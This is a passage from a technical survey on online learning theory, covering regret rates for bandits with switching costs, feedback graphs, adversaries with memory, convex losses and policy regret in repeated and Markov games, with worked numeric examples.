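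The bound for general c also limits learners with no switching cost. Suppose a learner guarantees regret of at most R, not counting switches, and makes at most S switches. With a switching cost of R/S, its total regret would be at most 2R. This total must satisfy the lower bound for c = R/S, which is of order (R/S)^{1/3} × k^{1/3} × T^{2/3}. Solving for R shows that R is at least of order T × √(k/S), up to logarithmic factors.

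Dekel and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of actions, an adversary can force a learner that guarantees regret of order T^α to make about T^{2(1−α)} switches. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Guaranteed regret | For a million rounds | Switches the adversary can force | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^{1/2} | 1,000 | T | 1,000,000 |
| T^{2/3} | 10,000 | T^{2/3} | 10,000 |
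| T^{3/4} | 31,600 | T^{1/2} | 1,000 |
| T^{9/10} | 251,000 | T^{1/5} | 16 |

For any bandit algorithm that guarantees regret of order √T, including EXP3, some sequence of losses makes the number of switches grow as T, up to logarithmic factors. Follow the Lazy Leader and the Shrinking Dartboard switch rarely and keep the √T rate under full information, but no version of EXP3 can do both with bandit feedback.

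Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, study learners with a fixed budget of S free switches. Dekel and colleagues had treated the number of actions as a constant in this trade-off. Altschuler and Talwar work out how it enters and keep track of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound of order

T × √(k/S) / (log T)^{3/2}.

They also show that dividing the rounds into blocks is nearly optimal for this problem. With S blocks of T/S rounds and a base algorithm whose regret over S decisions is of order √(kS), the total regret is of order (T/S) × √(kS) = T × √(k/S).

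For two actions and a million rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 141,000 with a budget of 100 switches and 14,100 with a budget of 10,000. Quadrupling the budget halves the regret, up to S = T. Under full information, increasing the budget beyond about √T switches barely reduces the regret. With a budget of less than k/2, a bandit learner can't try half of the actions, so it may never find the only good one.

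Altschuler and Talwar give a second proof of their lower bound that uses the multi-scale walk directly. They set the gap to √(k/S), up to logarithmic factors, which is just small enough that a player limited to S switches cannot identify the best action.

### Binary losses and longer memories

Dekel and colleagues extend the lower bound to losses that are always 0 or 1, such as whether a visitor clicks on a page. Where the original adversary would assign an action a loss of 0.48, the new one assigns a loss of 1 with probability 0.48 and a loss of 0 otherwise. The expected losses and the gap stay the same, but the learner's observations are noisier. This can't make the best action easier to find, so the T^{2/3} rate still holds.

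Switching costs are a special case of memory 1, so the lower bound also applies to adversaries with any memory m of at least 1. Together with the upper bound that Arora and colleagues proved using blocks, it establishes T^{2/3} as the rate for policy regret against limited memory under bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. However, the upper bound also grows as m^{1/3} when the learner knows m, while the lower bound does not grow with m.

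### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the learner's loss depends on its current state and its action, and the action influences which state comes next. In the adversarial version, an adversary chooses the losses for every round, while the rules for moving between states stay fixed. A bandit with switching costs is a simple example with k states, where the state is the learner's previous action. Choosing a different action from the previous one adds 1 to the loss.

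The T^{2/3} lower bound therefore carries over to this larger class of problems. If each action leads to a definite next state, the rate is also achievable. Dekel and Hazan (2013), in *Better Rates for Any Adversarial Deterministic MDP*, gave an algorithm with regret of order T^{2/3} compared with the best fixed policy, where the best earlier bound was T^{3/4}. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.)

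The lower bound does not apply to every Markov decision process. Chandrasekaran and Tewari (2021), in *Learning in Online MDPs*, compare communicating and ergodic processes. In a communicating process, the learner can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In an ergodic process, each fixed policy has a single recurring set of states, which the learner eventually reaches from any starting state. With bandit feedback, the optimal rate is T^{2/3} for communicating processes with deterministic transitions, but √T for ergodic processes that also meet a condition on how often each policy visits each state.

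The switching-cost example is communicating, since the learner can reach any state by choosing the corresponding action. It is not ergodic, because the policy "repeat the previous action" keeps the learner forever in whichever state it started in. In an ergodic process, no policy can keep the learner in different states depending on where it started.

Chandrasekaran and Tewari also asked whether the higher rate comes from the structure of the states or from the bandit feedback. They found that full information lowers the rate for communicating processes to √T, with a mild extra condition if the transitions are random. The higher rate therefore requires both states in which the learner can remain and feedback that covers only what it does there.

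### Later uses of the walk

Dekel and colleagues expected the multi-scale walk to be useful for other problems, and researchers have since adapted it to several. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014) replaces the fixed parent rule with a random one whose average width is of order log T.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) builds on the same lower bound in its proof for metrical task systems, where an algorithm incurs costs both for being in a state and for moving to another. Unlike a bandit learner, the algorithm sees a round's costs before it decides whether to move, so the proof needs a sequence of costs designed to make this preview useless.

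*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* deals with learners that may also see the losses of some actions they did not choose. The original walk fails if a third action reveals the losses of both A and B, because playing that action once would reveal the fixed gap between them. The 2026 version adds noise to the gap itself, so even seeing both losses gives the learner only weak evidence about which action is better.

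## 2013 to 2026: how feedback and the form of the losses change the rate

A bandit learner with switching costs has regret of order T^{2/3} because it sees only one loss per round and incurs a cost when it switches to observe another action. With full information, the rate drops to √T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2013 that full information does not help this much against every adversary with a short memory. An adversary that remembers two past actions can force regret of order T^{2/3} even if the learner sees the current loss of every action.

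### Full information against an adversary with memory

The adversary plays the switching-cost game one round late. Let ℓ_1, ℓ_2, ... be the underlying losses from the random-walk lower bound. In round t, every action has the same loss:

f_t = ℓ_{t−1}(x_{t−1}), plus 1 if x_{t−1} differs from x_{t−2}.

The current action x_t does not appear in this formula. Suppose the learner played A in round 7 and B in round 8, and the underlying losses in round 8 were 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. In round 9, a learner with full information sees a loss of 1.3 for both actions. It can subtract the switching cost to recover B's underlying loss of 0.3, but it never learns that A's was 0.5. Full information therefore gives it only one distinct number, which a bandit learner in the ordinary switching-cost game would have seen a round earlier.

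The learner's total loss over T rounds also equals that of a bandit learner who makes the same choices over T − 1 rounds with switching costs. Each fixed action's total loss is likewise the same in both games. The two learners therefore have equal regret, so the earlier lower bound for bandits with switching costs gives a lower bound of (T − 1)^{2/3}/40 for the full-information learner.

Hedge does far worse than this bound. The losses it receives are equal across actions in every round, so its weights never change and it keeps switching at random. Its policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T, although its standard regret is zero.

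The result also shows that switching rarely is not enough against every adversary with limited memory. The earlier lazy full-information methods also need to know what each action would have lost if the learner had already been playing it. With switching costs, the learner can calculate this by subtracting the known switching cost, but a general adversary can choose the current losses so that the learner can infer nothing about it from them.

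*Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* defines counterfactual feedback, under which the learner sees the whole function f_t after each round, and so learns what it would have lost after any history. With two actions and a memory of 1, the learner sees one number per round under bandit feedback, two under full information and four under counterfactual feedback. Counterfactual feedback restores the √T rate for any fixed memory, a result the paper credits to György and Neu.

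The 2013 construction needs a memory of 2. For memory 1 with full information, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues knew only that the rate was between √T and T^{2/3}. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, closed this gap with a small change. Their adversary charges the underlying loss a round late, as before, but charges for a switch at once:

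f_t = ℓ_{t−1}(x_{t−1}), plus 1 if x_t differs from x_{t−1}.

This depends only on the current and previous actions. With full information, the learner now sees two numbers, one for repeating its action and one for switching. The second is always 1 higher, which the learner already knew, so it again learns only the underlying loss of the action it played.

Feng and Loh take the underlying losses from the multi-scale random walk, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and obtain a lower bound of T^{2/3}/(500 log₂ T) for a game of T + 1 rounds. This is only about 1 for a million rounds, so the useful part of the bound is its growth rate. Together with the upper bound from playing in blocks, it shows that regret also grows as T^{2/3} under full information, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed memory length of at least 1. Switching costs are unusually easy compared with other kinds of memory under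 full information.

### Feedback graphs

Many problems lie between bandit feedback and full information. A shop that sells a product at $10 knows that it would also have sold at $8, but if nobody buys at $10, the shop doesn't learn whether it would have sold at $8. A feedback graph describes a simpler case, in which the learner's action alone determines which losses it sees. An arrow from action i to action j means that playing i reveals the current loss of j. Each action has an arrow only to itself under bandit feedback, and to every action, including itself, under full information.

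Alon and colleagues classified these graphs in 2015 for oblivious adversaries without switching costs. A graph is strongly observable if each action's loss is revealed either by that action itself or by every other action. The rate is then √T. If some action fails this test but every action's loss is still revealed by at least one action, the graph is weakly observable. The rate is then T^{2/3}, because the learner must sometimes play a bad action to observe the losses of other actions. If there is an action whose loss is never revealed, regret is linear.

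This classification cannot explain the effect of switching costs, since bandit feedback and full information are both strongly observable. Feng and Loh proved that switching costs force T^{2/3} regret on any strongly observable graph with a pair of actions that no single action reveals together. They did not settle the graphs in which, for every pair, some action reveals both.

A plausible guess was that the learner needs one action that reveals all losses. In 2026, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found the exact condition, in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, and it is different. The rate with switching costs is √T, up to logarithmic factors, if and only if the graph is strongly revealing:

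for every pair of actions, at least one of the two reveals the losses of both.

Two graphs with three actions show why the guess fails.

- In a cycle, A reveals the losses of A and B, B reveals those of B and C, and C reveals those of C and A. No action reveals everything, but the learner can compare any two actions while playing one of them. The rate is √T.
- In the other graph, R reveals all three losses, while U and V each reveal only their own. To compare U with V, the learner must either switch between them or leave both for R. If R is a poor action, each visit costs it something. The rate is T^{2/3}.

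A single bad pair of actions is enough to raise the rate, however much the other actions reveal. The two actions may be like U and V, or each may reveal the other's loss but not its own. In the second case, a learner playing either action still sees only one of the two losses.

When a graph is observable but not strongly revealing, regret is of order γ^{1/3} × T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all losses. Under bandit feedback, γ equals the number of actions k, which gives the familiar k^{1/3} factor. If one action reveals all losses, γ is 1 and regret hardly depends on k. A version of the proofs is also published in the proof-checking language Lean.

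### How a learner can make comparisons pay for themselves

The smallest strongly revealing graph has two actions, one that reveals both losses and one that reveals nothing. Learning with this graph is called apple tasting, after a sorter who can tell whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

It looks as hard as the bandit problem. If the blind action is better, the learner should play it, but then it can notice a change only by switching to the revealing action. A learner that makes such visits for a fixed number of rounds ends up with regret of order T^{2/3}. The 2026 paper avoids this by letting the observed losses decide how long each visit lasts:

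1. The learner normally plays the blind action. In each round, it starts a visit to the revealing action with a small probability κ.
2. During a visit, it keeps a running total of how much more the revealing action has lost than the blind one.
3. It stays as long as this total is below zero, and goes back once it is not.

Suppose the revealing action loses 0.5 less than the blind one in the first round of a visit, then 0.3 less, 0.4 more and 0.6 more. The running totals are −0.5, −0.8, −0.4 and 0.2, so the visit ends after four rounds with an extra loss of 0.2. The extra loss from a visit is at most 1, because the total is at most zero before the last round and one round changes it by at most 1. Each visit also requires two switches, which add 2 in switching costs. Over a million rounds with κ = 0.001, the learner makes at most 1,000 visits on average, so its expected total loss, including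 switching costs, is at most 3,000 more than that of always playing the blind action.

If the revealing action is better in the long run, a visit started in certain rounds would never end. The learner misses at most 1/κ such rounds on average before it starts a visit in one, and each miss adds at most 1 to the regret. With the other visits included, the regret against the revealing action is at most 4,000. This bound equals the one for Follow the Lazy Leader with full information, and it grows as √T when κ is 1/√T.

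A bandit learner cannot use the rule, because while it plays one action it cannot tell whether staying is paying off.

The rule can't be applied consistently to the three-action cycle. A is the revealing action when the learner compares it with B but the blind one when the learner compares it with C, so each of the three pairs would have the learner rest at a different action. The general algorithm therefore uses a softer version of the rule. It moves slowly and at random among the actions, spending more time on those with lower estimated losses, and tilts each move slightly toward actions that have just done better. The size of the tilt is known, so the algorithm can correct its loss estimates for it. The reduction in loss from the tilt offsets the regret caused by errors in those estimates.

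This result establishes the rate but gives no useful guarantee at realistic horizons. The upper bound contains a factor of 2^40, about a trillion, and for three actions it falls below T only after about 4 × 10^31 rounds.

Strongly revealing graphs help only against switching costs. Full information is strongly revealing, but Feng and Loh show that an adversary with a memory of 1 can still force T^{2/3} regret under full information. Against a general adversary with memory m, they show that playing in blocks achieves T^{2/3} regret on every strongly observable graph and T^{3/4} on weakly observable graphs, where their lower bound is T^{2/3}.

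### Buying extra observations

In a feedback graph, the learner must play an action to see the losses it reveals. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023) remove this restriction in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*. Their learner receives bandit feedback, incurs switching costs, and can also observe the losses of other actions in any round, up to B extra observations in total.

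A small budget does not improve the rate. Up to logarithmic factors, regret remains of order k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} until B reaches that same size. Beyond this point, it falls to

T × √(k/B).

For two actions and a million rounds, the threshold is about 12,600 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret is about 4,500 with 100,000 observations and about 1,400 with a million, which amounts to full information. Past the threshold, halving the regret requires four times as many observations.

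The threshold matches the number of switches a bandit learner can make without worsening its regret rate on the hardest loss sequences, where only switches help it distinguish the actions. In the lower bound of Cheng and colleagues, S switches and B extra observations contribute information in the same way, through √S and √B, but only the switches add to the regret. A budget B much smaller than the number of switches the learner would make anyway therefore adds little information.

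The same reasoning implies that most bandit feedback is redundant. Cheng and colleagues show that a learner playing in blocks can look at its loss in only one randomly chosen round per block and still achieve the T^{2/3} rate. In the example above, it could ignore all but about 12,600 of its million observations.

With switching costs, the regret rate depends on which losses the learner sees as well as how many. If it sees one loss per round, as under bandit feedback, but for an action drawn at random instead of the one it played, its regret is of order √(kT ln k), compared with k^{1/3} × T^{2/3} for a learner that sees the loss of its own action. The random observations let the learner form unbiased estimates of every action's loss without switching, so it can use the Shrinking Dartboard algorithm. Without switching costs, the two kinds of observation give the same rate.

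### Losses drawn independently

The T^{2/3} lower bound also depends on the random walk making losses correlated across rounds. If the losses in each round are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a learner can find the better action by comparing average losses after only a few switches.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used this in 2013 to get close to √T regret with bandit feedback and switching costs. Their learner eliminates actions in stages:

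1. Stage s lasts T^{1−1/2^s} rounds, so the exponents are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.
2. In each stage, the learner plays every remaining action for one unbroken run, all of equal length.
3. At the end of the stage, it drops any action whose average loss exceeds the lowest average by more than the likely sampling error.

In a game of a million rounds, the first four stages last about 1,000, 31,600, 177,800 and 421,700 rounds, and the fifth lasts for the rest. With two actions, the learner switches fewer than ten times, whereas finding the better action in the random walk takes about 10,000 switches.

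The stages grow at this rate so that each adds about the same regret. After the second stage, the sampling error is about 1/√31,600, or 0.0056, ignoring constants. A surviving action can be worse than the best by about this much, and playing it throughout the third stage adds regret of about 177,800 × 0.0056, or roughly 1,000, which is √T. The number of stages grows only as ln ln T.

The 2013 theorem gives regret of order √(T ln ln ln T), but its proof sums one term of order √T per stage, which seems to add a factor of ln ln T that the theorem omits. The difference is tiny at any realistic horizon. Simchi-Levi and Xu later achieved regret of √(kT), up to logarithmic factors, with about k ln ln T switches.

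### Losses that combine recent choices

An adversary can have memory without imposing switching costs. In a composite loss, each action has an underlying loss in each round, and the learner suffers a known function of the underlying losses of its last few choices. If the function is the maximum of the last two, a bad choice counts both in the round it is made and in the next. If it is the minimum, a learner that makes a bad choice right after a good one suffers only the good choice's underlying loss in that round.

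*Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* proves that both cases are as hard as switching costs under bandit feedback, with regret of order T^{2/3} up to logarithmic factors. Neither function mentions switching, so the adversary has to build a switching cost out of the losses themselves. With the minimum, it does this by adding a spike to one action's underlying loss in one round and to the other action's in the next. Suppose both losses are otherwise 0.5 and a spike adds 0.2:

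| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying loss of A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Underlying loss of B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A learner that stays with either action hits one spike, which the minimum cancels, so its loss in round 2 is 0.5. A learner that switches from A to B hits both spikes and loses 0.7. Switching from B to A adds no loss, but the adversary chooses the order of the spikes at random, so a switch adds 0.1 on average. The learner can't time its switches to avoid the spikes, because the spikes are small compared with the random steps of the underlying walk.

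With the maximum, the adversary puts both spikes on the same action. A learner that does not switch has an even chance of avoiding both, while one that switches always hits exactly one.

Weighted sums are easier. If the observed loss is half the current underlying loss plus half the previous one, a learner that knows the previous value can solve for the current one. If the previous underlying loss was 0.4 and the observed loss is 0.5, the current underlying loss is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. Except in the last few rounds, each choice adds the same amount to the total loss whatever the learner plays before or after it. The learner therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem, and its regret is of order √(mTk ln k).

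If the loss in each round is the underlying loss from d rounds earlier, the learner can handle the delay by running d + 1 copies of EXP3 in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Delay alone thus leaves the rate at √T. In the constructions of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and of Feng and Loh, the delay hides the losses from a learner with full information, and the learner incurs switching costs to find them.

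The 2014 paper left open which other combining functions are hard.

### Convex losses and small steps

A learner that chooses from a continuous range can change its decision gradually, which is impossible when the actions are separate. *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (Anava, Hazan and Mannor, 2013) used this to reach √T policy regret without grouping rounds into blocks. The best earlier bound for convex losses was T^{2/3}.

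Their learner picks a point in a convex set, receives counterfactual feedback, and has a loss that depends on its last m + 1 points. The loss must be convex as a function of a single repeated point, and it may change only slightly when the recent points change slightly. The learner calculates what its loss would be if it had been at its current point all along. This loss is a function of one point, and the learner takes a small step to reduce it, as in gradient descent.

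Two sources of regret then need to be small:

- A standard analysis covers the imagined losses. With steps of size η, regret on them is of order 1/η + ηT.
- The real losses differ from the imagined ones because the last m points were not quite the same as the current one. But the learner moved by at most about η in each round, so these points are all close by, and the difference per round is of order m^{3/2} × η.

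Both are of order √T when η is of order 1/√T. Tuning η to m as well gives a bound that grows as m^{3/4} × √T.

Suppose a learner chooses a number between 0 and 1 each round, and the distance it moves is added to its loss. If it moves by at most 0.001 per round, movement adds at most 1,000 to its loss over a million rounds, yet it can still cross the whole range in 1,000 rounds. A learner that can choose only 0 or 1 adds 1 to its loss every time it switches. It could change its probabilities by only 0.001 per round, but its loss depends on the actions it draws, which still jump between 0 and 1.

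For losses that can change abruptly with the history, the paper extends the Shrinking Dartboard to convex sets. This algorithm keeps both its regret and its number of switches to order √(T ln T). If the losses instead curve upward strongly enough around their minimum, the gradual method has regret of order ln T.

Kumar and colleagues later proved lower bounds for convex losses with memory. Their adversary divides the game into blocks and draws a random sign for each. The losses in a block depend only on decisions up to the block's first round, so the learner sees the sign too late to respond. The learner's expected total loss is zero, while the best fixed point in hindsight benefits from whichever sign was more common.

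Anava and colleagues also tested their approach on ten pairs of related stocks, such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi. The learner adjusted its holdings to keep a portfolio's price swinging around a stable average, and a fixed trading rule then bought low and sold high. Their approach returned 98% over 16 months, compared with 84% and 60% for two standard methods and 103% for the best fixed holdings in hindsight, though one of the standard methods was slightly ahead after eight months. The test ignored transaction costs, the most obvious cost of changing a portfolio.

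### Tallying bandits

Malik and colleagues restrict the adversary in another way. In their tallying bandit, an action's average loss depends on how often the learner has played it in the last m rounds. For example, a listener may enjoy a song less the more often a music service has played it recently. The learner doesn't know how the loss depends on the count, but the relationship stays the same throughout the game.

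A fixed action can be a very weak benchmark here. If each of two songs is enjoyable once but annoying when repeated, alternating between them beats always playing either one. Malik and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best sequence of actions. Competing with that sequence is usually hopeless against an adversary with memory, but counts are much simpler than histories, so with ten actions and m = 10, the learner has to estimate at most 100 average losses.

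Their algorithm achieves regret of order mk√T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better than order √(mkT). Regret therefore grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, even with bandit feedback and a more demanding comparison. The random-walk argument doesn't apply because the average losses don't drift.

### Rates by feedback and adversary

The table shows how regret grows with T for a fixed number of actions and a fixed memory m, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* has since shown that the rate for bandits with switching costs, including the logarithmic factor, is (T/ln T)^{2/3}. Regret is measured against the best fixed action, except for tallying bandits. A dash means that the combination does not arise or the works above do not treat it.

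| Feedback and losses | Oblivious | Switching costs | Memory m ≥ 1 | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | √T | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} | T |
| Bandit, independent draws | √T | √T | – | – |
| Bandit, minimum or maximum of the last two losses | – | – | T^{2/3} | – |
| Bandit, weighted sum of recent losses | – | – | √T | – |
| Bandit, tallying | – | – | √T | – |
| Bandit plus B extra observations, B above T^{2/3} | √T | T/√B | T^{2/3} | T |
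| Weakly observable graph | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} | between T^{2/3} and T^{3/4} | T |
| Strongly observable graph, not strongly revealing | √T | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} | T |
| Strongly revealing graph | √T | √T | T^{2/3} | T |
| Full information | √T | √T | T^{2/3} | T |
| Counterfactual | √T | √T | √T | T |
| Counterfactual, convex losses | √T | √T | √T | – |

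## 2018 to 2026: adversaries with a fixed rule of response

The adversaries that force T^{2/3} regret react to the learner's recent actions and also change the underlying losses from round to round in ways the learner can't predict. Since 2018, several papers have studied adversaries that only react. Such an adversary remembers the learner's last m actions or strategies and responds to a given sequence of them in the same way regardless of the round.

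### A rule that sets the two kinds of regret against each other

Even a simple fixed rule can make it impossible to keep both standard regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves this with two actions and an adversary that remembers the last two. Converted from utilities to losses, its rule is:

| Last two actions | A now | B now |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Anything else | 1 | 1 |

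Always playing A loses 0.5 per round. Playing B after two A's loses nothing in that round but loses 1 in each of the next two rounds. The table gives the average long-run loss per round for three learners.

| Learner | Own loss | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, A, B in rotation | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Whenever the learner plays A after two A's, its standard regret against B grows by 0.5, so a learner with low standard regret must rarely do this. But a learner that never does it has at most one loss-free round in three, so it loses at least 2/3 per round on average, compared with 1/2 for always playing A. For every learner, policy regret plus a third of standard regret is at least about T/6. The game of C and D has the same kind of conflict between the two regrets, with a memory of only 1.

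(The published proof concludes that a learner with low standard regret must lose almost 1 per round. The rotation A, A, B disproves this, but the theorem still holds with a smaller constant.)

The theorem depends on the adversary treating A and B differently. The paper's informal description makes the rule symmetric, so two B's followed by an A would also lose nothing. A learner could then repeat A, A, B, B and have no regret of either kind.

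### Opponents who are learning too

The conflict can disappear if the adversary is another player who is trying to do well. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* considers two players who repeat the same game, each using a stable algorithm with low standard regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last m actions would hardly change what it does next.

Hedge and EXP3 are both stable. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, one observation shifts Hedge's probabilities by about 1/1,000, so replacing the last m = 10 observations shifts them by about 0.01. Summed over all rounds, the shift is of order m√T, here 10,000. Policy regret differs from standard regret only because it accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different actions, so it is at most standard regret plus an amount of order m√T.

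However, this result uses a weaker definition of policy regret. An opponent running Hedge remembers the whole game, but the 2018 definition replaces only the learner's last m actions before each round and leaves the earlier history as it was. This can hide a large loss. Suppose the learner's losses are:

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays Up | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner plays Down | 1 | 0.3 |

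Suppose also that the opponent prefers L against Up and R against Down. Up is better for the learner whatever the opponent does, so two players running Hedge settle on Up and L, and the learner loses 0.6 per round. If the learner had played Down from the start, the opponent would have switched to R, and the learner would have lost about 0.3 per round. The learner's policy regret is therefore about 0.3 per round under the original definition. Under the 2018 definition it is close to zero, because ten rounds of Down would barely change the opponent's play.

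Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that the stability condition makes opponents insensitive to recent play, which limits how much they can adapt.

### Policy equilibria

When all players have low standard regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action if the others played as before. Policy regret accounts for how the others would react to such a switch, so describing the play of players with low policy regret requires a different notion of equilibrium.

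*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* defines a policy equilibrium by treating each player's move as a rule that maps the other player's last action to a reply. For a memory of 1, consider a probability distribution over pairs of these rules. If the players draw a new pair from it in every round, play moves randomly from one pair of actions to the next, with some set of long-run frequencies. The distribution is a policy equilibrium if, for at least one such set of frequencies, neither player could lower its average loss by switching to a fixed action while the other player's rules continued to react. If both players have sublinear policy regret, the frequencies of their play converge to the set of policy equilibria.

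Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria are not coarse correlated equilibria. In the paper's example, the row player chooses a or b and has these losses:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 0.25 | 1 |
| Row plays b | 0 | 1 |

The column player has the same loss whatever happens. It replies to a with c in the next round, and to b with d. If the row player always plays a, it loses 0.25 per round. If it always played b, it would lose 1 per round after the first, so it has no reason to switch and this is a policy equilibrium. It isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the row player would lose nothing by playing b if the column player kept playing c.

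### Markov games

In a Markov game, two players move through a series of states, and both players' actions affect the rewards and the next state. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. In each episode, it chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every state and step, and the adversary responds with its own policy. For example, a government might set tax rates, and citizens might respond by moving to places with lower taxes.

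Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, were the first to study policy regret in Markov games. Their adversary sees the learner's current policy before responding, and they count that policy as part of its memory, so an adversary with memory m = 1 responds to the current policy alone. If it always chooses its own best response, low policy regret means that the learner does nearly as well as a leader who commits to the best policy in advance, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

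As in bandits, an adversary with unlimited memory makes linear regret unavoidable. But in Markov games, limiting the adversary's memory doesn't guarantee fast learning. Even an adversary that ignores the learner can make learning very slow by switching among several policies, because the learner doesn't know which one it faces in a given episode. If the adversary has L policies and the game has S + SA states, where A is the number of the learner's actions, regret is at least of order √(T × (SA/L)^L). With two actions and S = L = 20, this is about 1,000 × √T, so the learner may make little progress in the first million episodes.

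Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore require the adversary to be stationary, meaning it uses one rule of response throughout. This still isn't enough, because the rule could assign an unrelated response to each policy, and the learner might then have to try every policy. With two actions, five states and five steps, there are 2^25 deterministic policies, or about 34 million.

Their remedy is a condition called consistency. If two of the learner's policies choose the same action in a particular state and step, the adversary must respond the same way there, whatever the policies do elsewhere. (With a longer memory, this applies to sequences of policies.) The learner then has to learn only one response for each combination of step, state and action, which in the example means 50 responses instead of 34 million.

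Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that self-interested opponents have reason to be consistent. But an opponent that plans ahead may not be, because its best move in one state can depend on what the learner will do in later states, which a consistent opponent can't take into account.

Against stationary, consistent adversaries with limited memory, a learner can achieve policy regret of order √T. When the memory length m is 1, the learner can change its policy in every episode without waiting for the adversary to adjust. For longer memories, the learner loses about m − 1 episodes after each change while the adversary adjusts, so it plays each test policy for a long run and eliminates poor policies in only about ln ln T stages. The regret bound for this method is also proportional to 1/√d, where d is the smallest probability of reaching any reachable state and action. Rare states can therefore make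 the bound very large, and it isn't known whether this dependence on d is necessary.

### Partial observation and doubling epochs

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the √T rate to games in which neither player sees the state directly. Each player receives only a signal about it in every step. The adversary's policy in episode t is

R(π_{t−m+1}, ..., π_t),

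where the π's are the learner's last m policies, including the current one, and R is a fixed response map. Once the learner has played the same policy π for m episodes in a row, the response settles at R(π, ..., π). Policy regret compares the learner's rewards with those of the best fixed policy against its settled response.

The learner starts with a set of possible models, each describing both the game and the adversary's responses. It divides the episodes into epochs and plays one policy per epoch. In epoch e, it does the following:

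1. It calculates how well each model explains all the data so far, and keeps those that fit almost as well as the best one.
2. Among the remaining models, it finds the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted reward, and adopts that policy.
3. It plays the policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes and discards the data, so that the adversary's response can settle.
4. It continues with the same policy for up to 2^e episodes. After each one, it checks whether the chosen model still fits the data nearly as well as the best model, and ends the epoch if it doesn't.
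5. It adds the new data to the old and starts the next epoch.

Because the maximum length doubles, a game of a million episodes contains at most 18 full epochs. The learner doesn't need to know T in advance.

The test in step 4 is essential because without it the learner would have to finish every epoch, and one bad choice could last for a large share of the game. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted reward favors policies the learner knows little about, since the data have not yet ruled out a good result. The paper gives an example in which a version with fixed epoch lengths has expected regret of at least T/4.

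### Where the √T bound comes from

Suppose the chosen model's predictions in epoch e are off by Δ. With high probability, the true model is among those the learner has kept, so the chosen model predicts at least as much reward as the best policy would earn. The learner's regret per episode is therefore at most the amount by which the model overestimates the reward of the learner's policy, which is at most HΔ.

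Evidence against a model that is off by Δ accumulates at a rate of about Δ² per episode, so the test ends the epoch after roughly β/Δ² episodes, where β is the amount of evidence required. A model that is off by 0.1 lasts for about 100β episodes, and one that is off by 0.01 lasts for about 10,000β. Small errors can persist for a long time, but they add little regret per episode.

The learner also can't keep running into surprises. The number of times it can choose a policy whose results its earlier data don't predict is limited by a quantity called the Eluder dimension, here d. If epoch e has n_e episodes of data and an error of Δ_e, the sum of n_e × Δ_e² over all epochs is at most about dβ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of n_e × Δ_e is then at most about √(dβT). Multiplying by H and adding the cost of warming up gives policy regret of order

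H√(dβT) + mH log T,

up to logarithmic factors.

The second term covers the warm-up episodes of the full epochs. Up to about √T epochs may end early, and these need warm-ups too. To keep the regret from these extra warm-ups within the first term, the test requires more evidence when the adversary has a longer memory. β therefore contains a part proportional to m, and the first term grows as √m for long memories.

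The lower bound is of order √(dT), which matches the upper bound in T and d. Its proof adapts the standard coin-tossing lower bound for bandits to a game in which the learner's first action leads to one of d states, one of which is slightly better than the rest. The adversary has only one possible action, so we can't infer from the bound how much regret the adversary's memory must add.

### What the result assumes

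The adversary's response has to be smooth. At each point in an episode, the adversary can use the learner's policy and its own observations to predict the learner's next action. If two policies lead to nearly the same prediction, the adversary must respond to them in nearly the same way. These predictions assume that the adversary follows a fixed reference policy, since otherwise they would depend on the response that the condition restricts. Sang and Nguyen-Tang showed by counterexample in 2025 that sublinear policy regret can be impossible without a condition of this kind. Like consistency, smoothness excludes adversaries that plan ahead, because the prediction concerns only the learner's action in the current step.

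Any two different models of the game must also lead to detectably different signals for the learner within the next κ steps, for some fixed κ. Otherwise, the learner might need exponentially many episodes to tell them apart. The proof further assumes that the true model is on the learner's list and that no possible course of an episode has a probability too close to zero.

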